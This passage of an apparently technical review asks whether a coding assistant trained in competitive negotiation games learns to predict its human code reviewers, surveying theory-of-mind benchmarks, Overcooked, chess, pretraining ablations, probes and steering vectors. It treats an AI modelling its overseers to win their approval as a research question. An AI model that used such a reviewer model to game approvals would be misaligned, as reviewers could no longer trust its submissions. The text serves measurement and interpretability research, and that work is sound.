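Under the Elo formula, a 238-point lead means an expected score of about 80% in games between the two. But the untrained model had lost three-quarters of its games through its own errors before its choice of strategy could matter, so the rating gap alone does not show that the trained model learned to outwit opponents.

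The trained models had learned to choose better moves as well as to use the required layout. Even when Nagar and Tan forced the untrained models to answer in that layout, those models named a best move at most 8% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for the trained ones.

Much of the improvement may come from learning which moves are legal. The task arbitrarily coded X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, and even in the correct layout the untrained 1.5-billion model gave a legal move only 11.7% of the time. On boards with at least five legal moves, choosing randomly among them would find a best move 39.2% of the time. The trained model found one 63.6% of the time, so it had also learned something about which moves are good.

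This resembles SPIRAL's base model, which did worse at tic-tac-toe than a random player. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every version a list of legal moves and reporting forfeits separately. Excluding forfeited games from the win rate is not enough, because the few games an unreliable model completes may be unusually easy.

The equivalent mistake for the coding assistant would be to count an unreadable answer as a wrong prediction. If 10% of the starting checkpoint's answers were unreadable and it learned from the games to answer "accept" or "reject" every time, its accuracy could rise by several percentage points with no change in how it models the reviewer.

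### Rewarding answers about minds directly

Researchers can also remove the opponent but keep the mental-state reasoning by rewarding a model for correctly answering questions about what the people in a story believe. If this training improved predictions about reviewers as much as negotiation games did, competition would not be necessary for the improvement.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 3,200 such questions. Many were in the style of Hi-ToM, a set of computer-generated stories in which people enter rooms, move objects and leave. The hardest, fourth-order questions ask where one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks an object is. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hi-ToM rose from 52.2% to 83.3%, above GPT-4o's 69.0%. Even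 the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, went from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, although its training included questions only up to the third order.

Other results in the same study suggest that many of these questions don't require reasoning about minds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 88% shorter while its accuracy nearly doubled. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on the correct answers alone, with no reward and no written reasoning, brought it to 87.3% on Hi-ToM, better than reinforcement learning did. However, when Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the reasoning from a long-context version of the 7-billion-parameter model, with the conclusions removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

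Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested whether such gains carry over to different stories. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on seven combinations of three question sets and tested them on OpenToM, a fourth set with longer, more natural narratives. The trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step.

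The gains did not carry over to a different type of question about the same conversations. Training on yes-or-no questions about who holds a false belief raised accuracy on those questions from 27.0% to 91.5%. Accuracy on questions that asked for a list of the people who knew something was 43.0% before training and 40.9% after.

The model's results on Hi-ToM suggest that it had learned something other than how to follow beliefs through a story, since a reader who did that would find fourth-order questions the hardest. Before training, the model did best on first-order questions (65.8%) and much worse on fourth-order ones (34.2%). After training on the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had never been trained on. *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?* (Sarangi and Salam, 2026), a later version of the paper,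 adds that improvements on unfamiliar question sets came and went unpredictably during training and did not extend to other sets.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified the shortcut for Hi-ToM in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. The simple rule is to consider only the first person named in the question and answer with where the object was when that person left the scene. This gets 95% of all questions right, and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones, even though it ignores what everyone else believes.

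They argue that the failure to transfer comes from training data with shortcuts and not from reinforcement learning. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, another question set with shortcuts, its accuracy on that set rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Fine-tuning on the correct answers had nearly the same effect. On OpenToM, where they found no shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised accuracy from 46.4% to 89.1%, compared with 83.1% for fine-tuning on answers. Because the model had trained on OpenToM questions this time, the result shows that models can learn the task but doesn't test whether the skill transfers. However, Zhong and colleagues report better transfer to unfamiliar settings after training on data without shortcuts.

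Even without such a shortcut, a higher score may not reflect a better model of people. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model handles false beliefs partly with general mechanisms for noticing that a representation, such as a belief or an old photograph, no longer matches the world.

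These studies make belief questions harder to use as the training arm without competition. If the coding assistant trained on Hi-ToM and became no better at predicting its reviewer, that would not show that competition is necessary, because the assistant might only have learned to track where objects were when people left rooms. The arm would need data without shortcuts, and its training would have to improve performance on some unfamiliar test before a failure to predict reviewers better was much evidence that competition is needed.

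### The choice of opponents

Competitive training also comes in many versions, and a small change in the mix of opponents can change what a player learns. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained small neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands in which drawing the wrong card usually loses the game. The networks were not language models and had no human text to learn from.

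Each network trained in a league, a pool that contained fixed opponents and a growing number of its own earlier versions. Two of the training recipes differed in a single setting. In one, 40% of the decisions about whom to play next considered only fixed opponents, while the other had no such minimum. Eight networks from these two recipes reached a final tournament of 20:

| Measure | No minimum | 40% minimum |
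|---|---|---|
| Average score of two language models against these networks (%) | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Networks' win rate against a random player (%) | 89.7 | 93.9 |
| Networks' win rate against a rule-based program (%) | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Average place among the 20 trained networks (1 = best) | 14.0 | 17.7 |

The networks that faced more fixed opponents in training did better against outsiders and worse against other trained networks. The random player and the rule-based program had been in the training pool, so only the language models were new opponents. Illegal moves had almost no effect on the results against the language models, which were given a list of legal moves. One model chose an illegal move 21 times in 135,319 decisions, and the other never did.

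Ananda Kumar ran each recipe from only one random starting point, and only three of the tournament networks came from the recipe with the minimum, so the exact differences could be due to chance. Their direction fits He and colleagues' study, in which the hidden players' gains against Gemma did not carry over to Qwen3.8.

Across all 20 networks, the rank correlation between success against each other and success against the language models was −0.12, so a network's standing in the league barely predicted how it would do against a different kind of opponent. A reviewer, like the language models, is outside the league.

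## Removing human text from the pretraining

The opposite ablation keeps the negotiation games and removes what the coding assistant learned about people from text. Researchers would pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text with as little information about people as possible. They would then train both on the same games and measure how much each improves at predicting reviewers. If the second model improves as much as the first, competition can produce the gain without inherited knowledge of people. If it doesn't improve, the missing text mattered, though perhaps only because the model needed it to play the games at all.

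In the extreme case, a program never sees human data and learns only by playing. Researchers have built such programs for a cooking game and for chess, and compared them with programs that learned from people.

### Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The players cook three onions in a pot, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points.

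They chose a cooperative game because competition can hide a poor model of people. In a zero-sum game, a player who has planned for the worst can only gain from an opponent's mistake. In one example, a program that expects 3 points against a perfect opponent gets 7 when a person errs. In the cooperative version, the program aims for 8 points, relying on its partner to choose well, and gets 1 when the partner doesn't. The coding assistant's situation is like the cooperative one, since it gains nothing when a reviewer mistakenly rejects good work.

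Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players in half of the recordings. One agent then learned to cook with this human model as its partner. Two others learned without human data, one by self-play and one in a population of agents that played with each other. Sixty people then each played with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

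The agents without human data had developed habits that people don't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if traffic would flow in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own choices as predictions of what its human partner would do, and these predictions were poor. This shows that the agents behaved unlike people, but not how well they could have predicted a partner's actions, because an agent can act differently from its partner and still predict the partner well.

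Later work weakened the case for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with 32 self-play partners, each saved at the beginning, middle and end of its training, so that the agent met beginners as well as experts. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a human model. Including the less skilled partners more than doubled the team's average deliveries when the other chef was a network that imitated people, from 4.7 for a version of the agent that had met only fully trained partners to 10.6.

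Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might do better if the agent had to work in many different kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, using a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. They paired their self-play agent with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It outscored an agent trained in those kitchens by Strouse's method, but not the best specialized method. It also collided with people least often, and Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. Such a norm helps with almost any partner and doesn't require predicting what a particular partner will do.

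*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on prediction. Its agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens and also learned to predict the kitchen's next state, which depends partly on the partner's move. Without training on any human data, the agent predicted the movements of 73 human participants better than chance. A probe that estimated AI partners' skill from the agent's activations also loosely tracked how much experience the human partners reported.

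So a program can learn to predict people to some extent without learning from them. But a program that always predicted "stay" might also beat chance, because Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely move in this game. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original game is inadequate for testing coordination with new partners, and adds hidden information so that players have to interpret each other's behavior. These agents also learned by cooperating, so their success doesn't show what they would learn by competing.

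### Chess

Chess allows a larger test, because websites record millions of human moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) took positions from online games and checked how often each program's move matched the human player's. They sorted the games into nine groups by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each group.

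Stockfish searches ahead using rules that experts wrote. Leela Chess Zero learns by self-play. Maia uses a network similar to Leela's, but each version learned from 12 million human games at one rating level. The table gives each program's accuracy on the group it predicted best:

| Program | Learned from | Best accuracy (%) | Rating of players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | Expert rules | 41.1 | 1900 |
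| Leela, early version | Self-play | 26.3 | 1100 |
| Leela, middle version | Self-play | 40.2 | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Self-play | 46.0 | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | Games of players rated about 1100 | 50.8 | 1200 |
| Maia 1900 | Games of players rated about 1900 | 52.9 | 1900 |

Leela matched more human moves as it got stronger, although it had learned nothing from human games. People try to play good moves, so a program that finds good moves will often match theirs. The coding assistant could improve in the same way if self-play made it better at finding bugs.

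Training on human games raised move-matching accuracy about seven percentage points above Leela's best result. Maia also learned how players of different strengths differ, since each version did best on players close to the level it was trained on. The middle version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. As in Overcooked, though, the test used Leela's own choice of move as its forecast, so the forecast could not account for a weak player's likely mistakes.

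Prediction has improved since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% accuracy for Maia-3 on a different set of online games. Predicting individual players also takes fewer of their games now, according to *Matilda* (2026). An earlier method adjusted Maia to one player and raised accuracy by four to five points, but it needed at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method, Maia4All, builds on what a model has already learned about other players and needs only about 20.

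ToMnet showed this benefit of good prior expectations on a small grid. A coding assistant pretrained without human text would lose that head start. It might still learn to read a reviewer, but only after seeing many more of their comments. Researchers should therefore compare assistants pretrained with and without human text at several numbers of past comments, to avoid mistaking slow learning for an inability to learn.

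### Varying the text before reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have filtered social or psychological text out of a language model's pretraining data, trained the model through competition, and then tested how well it predicts overseers. The closest experiments vary the pretraining mixture before reinforcement learning on mathematics.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures that included up to three sets of solved problems. Each set had its own recognizable format. Two were in program code and one was in ordinary sentences. Reinforcement learning consistently pushed a model toward writing solutions in just one of the formats from its pretraining.

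A modest change in the pretraining mixture could change which format became dominant. Before reinforcement learning, one model with 150 million parameters used the first code format in 62% of its solutions and the second in 28%, and reinforcement learning made the second dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model started with similar proportions, but the first format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower. Likewise, two assistants could seem equally good at predicting reviewers before the games but respond to the games quite differently because of their pretraining text.

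In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) came closer to the ablation needed here by removing one kind of content almost completely. They generated arithmetic word problems with different settings, such as a zoo or a school. They pretrained models on problems of up to 20 steps in setting A but only two-step problems in setting B, and varied the share of setting B. They then gave all the models the same reinforcement learning, half of it on problems in setting B.

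Models failed to transfer their skill to setting B when its problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the skill transferred even to 20-step problems. If predicting people works similarly, an assistant could apply what it learned in negotiation games to code review if its pretraining contained a little about reviewers, but not if it contained nothing.

A filter would then have to be extremely thorough. Suppose 30% of the pretraining text reveals something about how people think, and a filter removes 97% of that. The text it misses would make up about 1.3% of what remains. To get below 0.1%, the filter would have to catch about 99.8%. But these thresholds come from models with 100 million parameters doing arithmetic, and they could be very different for knowledge of people.

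The failure without any exposure is compatible with the Overcooked agents learning everything through reinforcement learning. A chef has only six possible actions, so even random play sometimes reaches a reward. As Yue and colleagues pointed out, a language model has far too many possible outputs for this to work.

### Text about people is everywhere

Before filtering, researchers have to decide which text is about people. Novels, forums and psychology textbooks clearly qualify, but programmers also explain their intentions in notes about code changes, and recipe writers warn against mistakes that cooks tend to make. A model can learn about authors even from text that never mentions people, as it did from Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia.

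Removing stories and conversations from the pretraining data may not remove all of the relevant mechanisms. Sahin and colleagues connect false-belief reasoning to mechanisms that also matter in tasks that describe no situation and use no natural language. A model might learn these mechanisms from code, so an improvement that remained after the filtering could still depend partly on pretraining.

Filtering can also damage the model's general command of language. Dialogue teaches a model to ask questions, make offers and respond to refusals, all of which it needs in a negotiation game. If the assistant trained on filtered text improved less, it might have lacked knowledge of people or been worse at conversation.

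Researchers could partly separate these explanations by pretraining a third model on text with the same amount removed at random. Before the games, they should also check that the filtered model understands the rules and can make sensible offers. Filtering could leave the model without some components or with components it never combines, which are the two problems Qu describes.

The difficulty of the games matters too. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning extended what a model could solve when the training problems were slightly too hard for it. The same negotiation game might be slightly too hard for the ordinary model and far too hard for the filtered one. Giving both models the same games may therefore be an unfair comparison, and researchers may need to include easier games for both.

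### Opponents that learned from people

Even a perfect filter would not isolate the effect of competition if the assistant then played against an ordinary language model. That model has learned from human text how people bargain, bluff and respond to unfair offers. By learning to predict it through competition, the assistant would also learn something about people that originally came from human text.

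Chess gives some evidence that language models carry human habits. On the test set used for Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues list GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, as matching 53.7% of human moves. That is more than the original Maia models (51.6%) or their successor Maia-2 (52.0%), which were trained on human games to imitate people. GPT-3.5's lead could be due to its access to the earlier moves in each game, which the Maia models lacked. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that this information adds about three points. Even so, a general language model came close to the specialized ones. In the hotel game that Shapira, Madmon and colleagues studied, language models' choices were also similar enough to people's to train a predictor of real people's decisions.

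Self-play from an ordinary checkpoint does not remove the problem, because both players start with the same human habits. Leela's self-play was different because it began with random moves. If a language model's starting checkpoint was pretrained on filtered text, its copy was too. But researchers would also have to keep models trained on unfiltered text out of every other part of the training, including simulated users, judges and any model that writes example games.

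The human habits may fade as training continues. Carroll and colleagues describe agents in the cooperative card game Hanabi that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a code that no person would immediately understand. Language models could develop similar conventions if they helped the models win. Researchers could track this change by comparing the opponent's moves at several points in training with the moves people make in the same positions. If the assistant's predictions of reviewers improved only while its opponent still played like a person, the improvement probably came from those human habits.

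### Partial remedies

With graded filtering, researchers do not need to remove every trace of people. They could train one model on all of the identified social text and others on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and none of it, replacing what they remove with other text of similar difficulty. If the gain from the games shrinks as the social text is removed, the gain probably depends on that text. A sudden drop would suggest a threshold like the one in the arithmetic experiment. If the gain hardly changes, either competition can produce it without that text or the filter missed the text that matters.

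Synthetic corpora give researchers more control over what the text contains, and a model can learn a good deal from them without training on ordinary web pages. *It's All Training* (2026) compares a 600-million-parameter model pretrained entirely on synthetic text with two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational web documents. The synthetic-text model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two received extra training in how to answer.

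A more precise ablation in the same work removed the written reasoning from the synthetic documents but kept the questions, the answers and the amount of training the same. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell by 9.1 points. Researchers could similarly generate two versions of each document, one that explains what the people in it believe and want and one that reports only what happened. However, if a model trained on human text writes both versions, its assumptions about people may remain in the second.

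Small models take little enough compute that pretraining can be repeated many times. But judging by the results of Rivière and colleagues and of Sarangi and Salam, they may have little social ability to remove and may struggle to learn any that generalizes. Results can also reverse with model size. In *Echo Chamber*, models with the same pretraining settled on program code at 150 million parameters and on ordinary sentences at one billion.

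Another approach is to leave the pretraining text alone and have the model play against invented populations with unfamiliar habits. One population might be negotiators who refuse any offer that repeats a number from the previous round. Researchers could also let small agents develop their own habits through independent self-play from random starting points. Zhang, Liang and colleagues found that some agents trained this way went clockwise around a kitchen while others went counterclockwise around the same one.

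After the games, the assistant would have to predict simulated reviewers with different invented habits, such as rejecting any change that edits the same file as the previous one. It could not have learned these habits from text, but text might have taught it how to look for patterns. Researchers would therefore have to give the starting checkpoint the same test, with prompts that tell it to look for a pattern. If the games improve its predictions of these reviewers well beyond what prompting achieves, they have probably taught it something about inferring an individual's habits. If they improve only its predictions of real reviewers, the improvement more likely comes from knowledge inherited from text.

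## Looking inside the network before and after training

Comparing the coding assistant's activations before and after the negotiation games takes much less compute than pretraining a language model again on filtered text. The comparison can show whether the starting checkpoint already contained the information about reviewers that the trained model relies on. The main difficulty is telling whether the network uses information or merely contains it.

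### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activation. Andreas used a probe on activations like these to recover an author's type. Researchers could build a probe for the assistant's reviewer in four steps:

1. Show the starting checkpoint a few hundred code changes, each with the reviewer's earlier comments, and record the activation *x* from one layer at the last token of each prompt.
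2. Label each activation with the verdict the reviewer actually gave.
3. Find weights *w* and an offset *b* that make the score *w*·*x* + *b* high for accepted changes and low for rejected ones. (The product *w*·*x* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.)
4. Test the probe on code changes left out of step 3.

Probing does not change the network. A common measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen accepted change higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

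A probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred examples, can fit almost any labels, even meaningless ones. Researchers use control tasks to measure how much this flexibility contributes to a probe's accuracy. For example, they might flip a coin for each file in the project and use the result to label every change to that file "accept" or "reject". A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which one goes with each file. If it predicts them as accurately as the real verdicts, its accuracy on the real verdicts is weak evidence that the network represents them.

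A probe may also detect particular words instead of something the network has computed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and compared them with classifiers given only the text. In one test set, both groups contained alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about killing a person or a Python process. The probes beat the best text classifier on this set by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. On a second set, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

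Sobotka and colleagues used a similar check for opponent models, training a predictor as simple as their probe on the visible record of the game. It was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. But it stayed near chance at identifying the opponent's type, so the probe must have used something the network had computed to do that. Base versions of the models gave similar results.

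A probe for the reviewer's verdict could succeed just by detecting bad code. Researchers can prevent this with pairs of prompts that contain the same code change but earlier comments from reviewers with different standards, one who would accept the change and one who would reject it.

### Applying the same probe after training

For the before-and-after test, researchers train the probe on the starting checkpoint and apply it to the trained model with the same weights and offset. They also train a new probe on the trained model for comparison. The AUCs in this table are invented:

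| Old probe, starting checkpoint | Old probe, trained model | New probe, trained model | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | The information was there before the games and stayed in place |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.90 | The trained model kept the old information and added to it |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 | The information is still there in a different form |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | The games weakened the information, or moved it to another layer or token |
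| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.80 | The information became readable during the games |

In the first case, the assistant's nine-point gain probably came from using the information better.

Tsatsos ran this test on four base models and two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and the other distilled, meaning fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average harmless request to the average harmful one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the first test set.

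A little geometry explains why a probe can survive such a rotation. Suppose accepted and rejected changes lie two standard deviations apart on average, with the same spread in every direction. A probe along exactly the right direction has an AUC of 0.92. After a rotation by an angle *θ*, the old probe picks up only cos *θ* of the separation:

| Rotation | Separation the old probe picks up | AUC of old probe | AUC of new probe |
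|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.92 |

If training rotates the direction that encodes a feature by 90 degrees, a probe fitted before training performs at chance, even though the network still encodes the feature. A probe's failure to transfer may therefore mean only that this direction has changed.

A probe can fail after even a trivial change to the input. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested a probe after adding learned vectors to a model's prompt. The probe had scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations, but scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the new ones. Meaningless padding of the same length lowered the scores by a similar amount. Both versions of the assistant should therefore receive identical prompts.

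If the geometry has changed, researchers can try to adapt the probe to the new model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) runs neutral, unlabeled text through two models, learns how their activations correspond, and uses this mapping to convert a probe for one model into a probe for the other. Leaving out labels matters because fitting the mapping to the reviewer's verdicts would in effect train a new probe.

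The results also depend on which token is probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) probed base and post-trained models for information about a text's authorship. Probes on the text transferred with little loss. But at the position where the model forms its answer, even newly trained probes separated the cases less well after post-training in four of six model families. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning suppresses a behavior quickly, while the representation behind it drifts slowly. If instruction tuning made the assistant worse at predicting reviewers, the model could still contain the relevant information, and training on the games could bring it back into use.

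Tsatsos left reinforcement learning out of the main study because the available checkpoints had barely changed. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, an angle of about one degree or less. A probe trained on the base model will usually still work on a network that has changed so little, so its success is weak evidence about any one ability. The small change could still include new information, because one degree amounts to about 2% of an activation's length and the information about a verdict might take up no more than that. Researchers should compare verdict probes trained on the network before and after reinforcement learning instead of relying on overall similarity.

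### Information the model has but doesn't use

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) showed that simple probes could recover what a character in a story believes, including false beliefs. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found similar information in a model that takes video as well as text. More recent work examines whether models act on this information.

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used matched pairs to study what people want when they show a model something they made, such as a birdhouse. Both versions end with the same message, and only an earlier sentence indicates whether the person wants recognition or criticism. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a probe identified the intent perfectly on wordings it had not trained on. A word-counting classifier got 48%, and probes trained on shuffled labels got at most 61%. In the base versions of this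 model and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was 99% accurate, so instruction tuning did not create the information.

Yet when people wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave it without unsolicited feedback only 65% of the time. Kwon changed the model's activations as it wrote its reply, adding a direction based on a probe's weights. This raised the figure to 98%, though at that strength it could also override an explicit request for feedback. Three of the six models tested had the problem of giving unsolicited feedback, and the other three already mostly responded as the person wanted.

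If the assistant has a similar gap with reviewers, competitive training could raise approvals by closing it. This is the second of the five explanations, in which the model connects an inherited human model to its actions. But in Kwon's main test, the person's wish appears almost outright. When the context only implied it (a birthday present for the sender's mother, or a piece for a portfolio), the probes still scored 87% to 95%, but the score from counting words also rose to 65%.

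*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model takes, both calculated from the belief that probes decode. Suppose probes show that the assistant gives one version of a change an 80% chance of approval and another version 55%. If approval is worth one point and the assistant submits the second version, its gap is 0.25.

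Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, in a grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Written reasoning reduced the average gap between the model's actions and its decoded beliefs from 0.467 to 0.268, even though those beliefs became less precise. Over the same period, a probe's accuracy at locating the model's position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states the probe had not trained on. The gap is a rough measure because it relies on values that the researchers inferred from the model's choices. Before reasoning, those values predicted only 29.2% of its actions on new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

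Attempts to change the model's actions by editing its activations show how hard it is to prove that a network uses a piece of information. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Replacing the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked at most 20.8% of the time, while replacing the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The failed edits do not prove that the model ignores the information, since a different edit might have worked.

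### Beliefs about one person's preferences

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues studied a task closer to the assistant's in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time are hidden from the model and stay the same throughout. An ideal program updates its beliefs about these preferences by Bayes' rule.

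They compared three versions of Gemma-2 9B, an open Google model. One had no training on the task, one had learned from users' true choices, and one had learned from the ideal program's recommendations. The percentages show how often each result matched the ideal program's recommendation, with guessing at about 33%:

| Version | Own recommendation | Recommendation decoded by a probe | Exact calculation from its decoded beliefs |
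|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the task | near 33% | 37% | not reported |
| Trained on true choices | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Trained on the ideal program | 84% | 87% | 86% |

The last column shows the results when an exact calculation replaces the network's own final step. This adds nine points for the model trained on true choices, which evidently had information about the user that it wasn't using, but only two points for the model trained on the ideal program.

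Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the beliefs affected the recommendations by injecting new beliefs. They averaged activations from cases with a strong preference, such as a liking for cheap flights, and blended the average into the network. They then checked whether its recommendation changed when Bayes' rule required a change and otherwise stayed the same. The model trained on the ideal program passed 77% of the time, and the one trained on true choices passed 52% of the time, close to chance. The beliefs could still be decoded in the upper layers, but injecting new ones there had no effect.

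Swapping beliefs between the two models showed that the better model both had better beliefs and used them better. The weaker model rose from 52% to 61% when given the better model's beliefs, while the better model fell from 77% to 61% when given the weaker model's beliefs.

This training was supervised and involved no opponent, but its result differs from Kwon's. In Kwon's work, base models already represented whether someone wanted praise or criticism. Before fine-tuning, a probe could read almost nothing about a user's hidden preferences from Gemma; afterward, it could. Text may teach models what to expect of people in general while leaving them poor at inferring one person's standards from a series of choices. If so, competitive training has more room to add an opponent model than a human model.

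### Carrying parts between networks

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a network's activations as it runs. The simplest kind is the average activation in cases that show a behavior minus the average in cases that don't. If a vector built from the starting checkpoint also steers the behavior in the trained model, the two networks share something that affects that behavior.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They first sorted a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the base model toward what the reasoning model would write. Then, as the base model worked on new problems, they added a vector whenever the two models predicted different next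 tokens, using the reasoning model's activations to choose which one.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage this combination recovered:

recovery = (combination − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1% and the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 95.8%. The base model steered with learned vectors scored 81.8%, recovering about 60% of the gap. Average recovery was about 76% across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three tests, but only 11% for four distilled models. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the learned vectors with random ones made the result worse than no steering. Choosing the type of vector at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

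They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use methods they already had. The evidence that they already had those methods is good but incomplete. The vectors were learned from the reasoning model's tokens, so they could have transferred some of its knowledge to the base model, although a handful of vectors can't hold much. The reasoning model also determined when to intervene every time. If the assistant is better mostly because it can tell when to consider the reviewer, that ability could still have come from reinforcement learning.

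*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies backtracking, where a model stops and tries another approach. The researchers gave reasoning written by a distilled model to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the base model's activations shortly before each point where the reasoning backtracked. A vector built from these activations made the distilled model backtrack, but never the base model. A vector built from the distilled model's activations never made the base model backtrack either. The two vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

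The base model thus had a relevant representation but did not use it to backtrack. Training apparently connected that representation to backtracking. The direction was also a poor probe, because it was often active when the model did not backtrack. A direction can influence a behavior without predicting it well, and a good probe can find information that has no influence on behavior. Ward and colleagues studied only one distilled model, so reinforcement learning might produce a different result.

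In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly by freezing the network and letting training adjust only a steering vector. In earlier work, training one vector per layer had matched training the whole network on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that means adjusting about 100,000 numbers instead of roughly 7 billion. Because so few numbers can hold little new knowledge, the frozen network must have supplied most of the ability.

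Part of the gain had a very simple explanation. A single vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full training, and its main effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the untrained model's prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the word was "Step". Any test of the assistant should look for equally simple explanations before attributing a gain to a better model of the reviewer.

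The vectors also transferred between related models, though unevenly. Vectors trained on three base models gave the instruction-tuned versions 55% to 94% of the gain from those versions' own vectors. In the other direction, the figure was only 28% to 38%. By this measure, Sinii and colleagues found that instruction tuning preserves much of what a base model's vectors act on, but that vectors trained on the tuned model depend partly on what the tuning changed.

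### Features that two networks share

Probes look only for what researchers thought to label. A crosscoder compares two networks without labels. It learns a large dictionary of features, directions that often correspond to something recognizable, and describes each activation by a small number of them. Every feature has a separate vector for each network. For a feature whose vectors have lengths *d*₀ in the starting checkpoint and *d*₁ in the trained model, researchers calculate

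*r* = *d*₁ / (*d*₀ + *d*₁)

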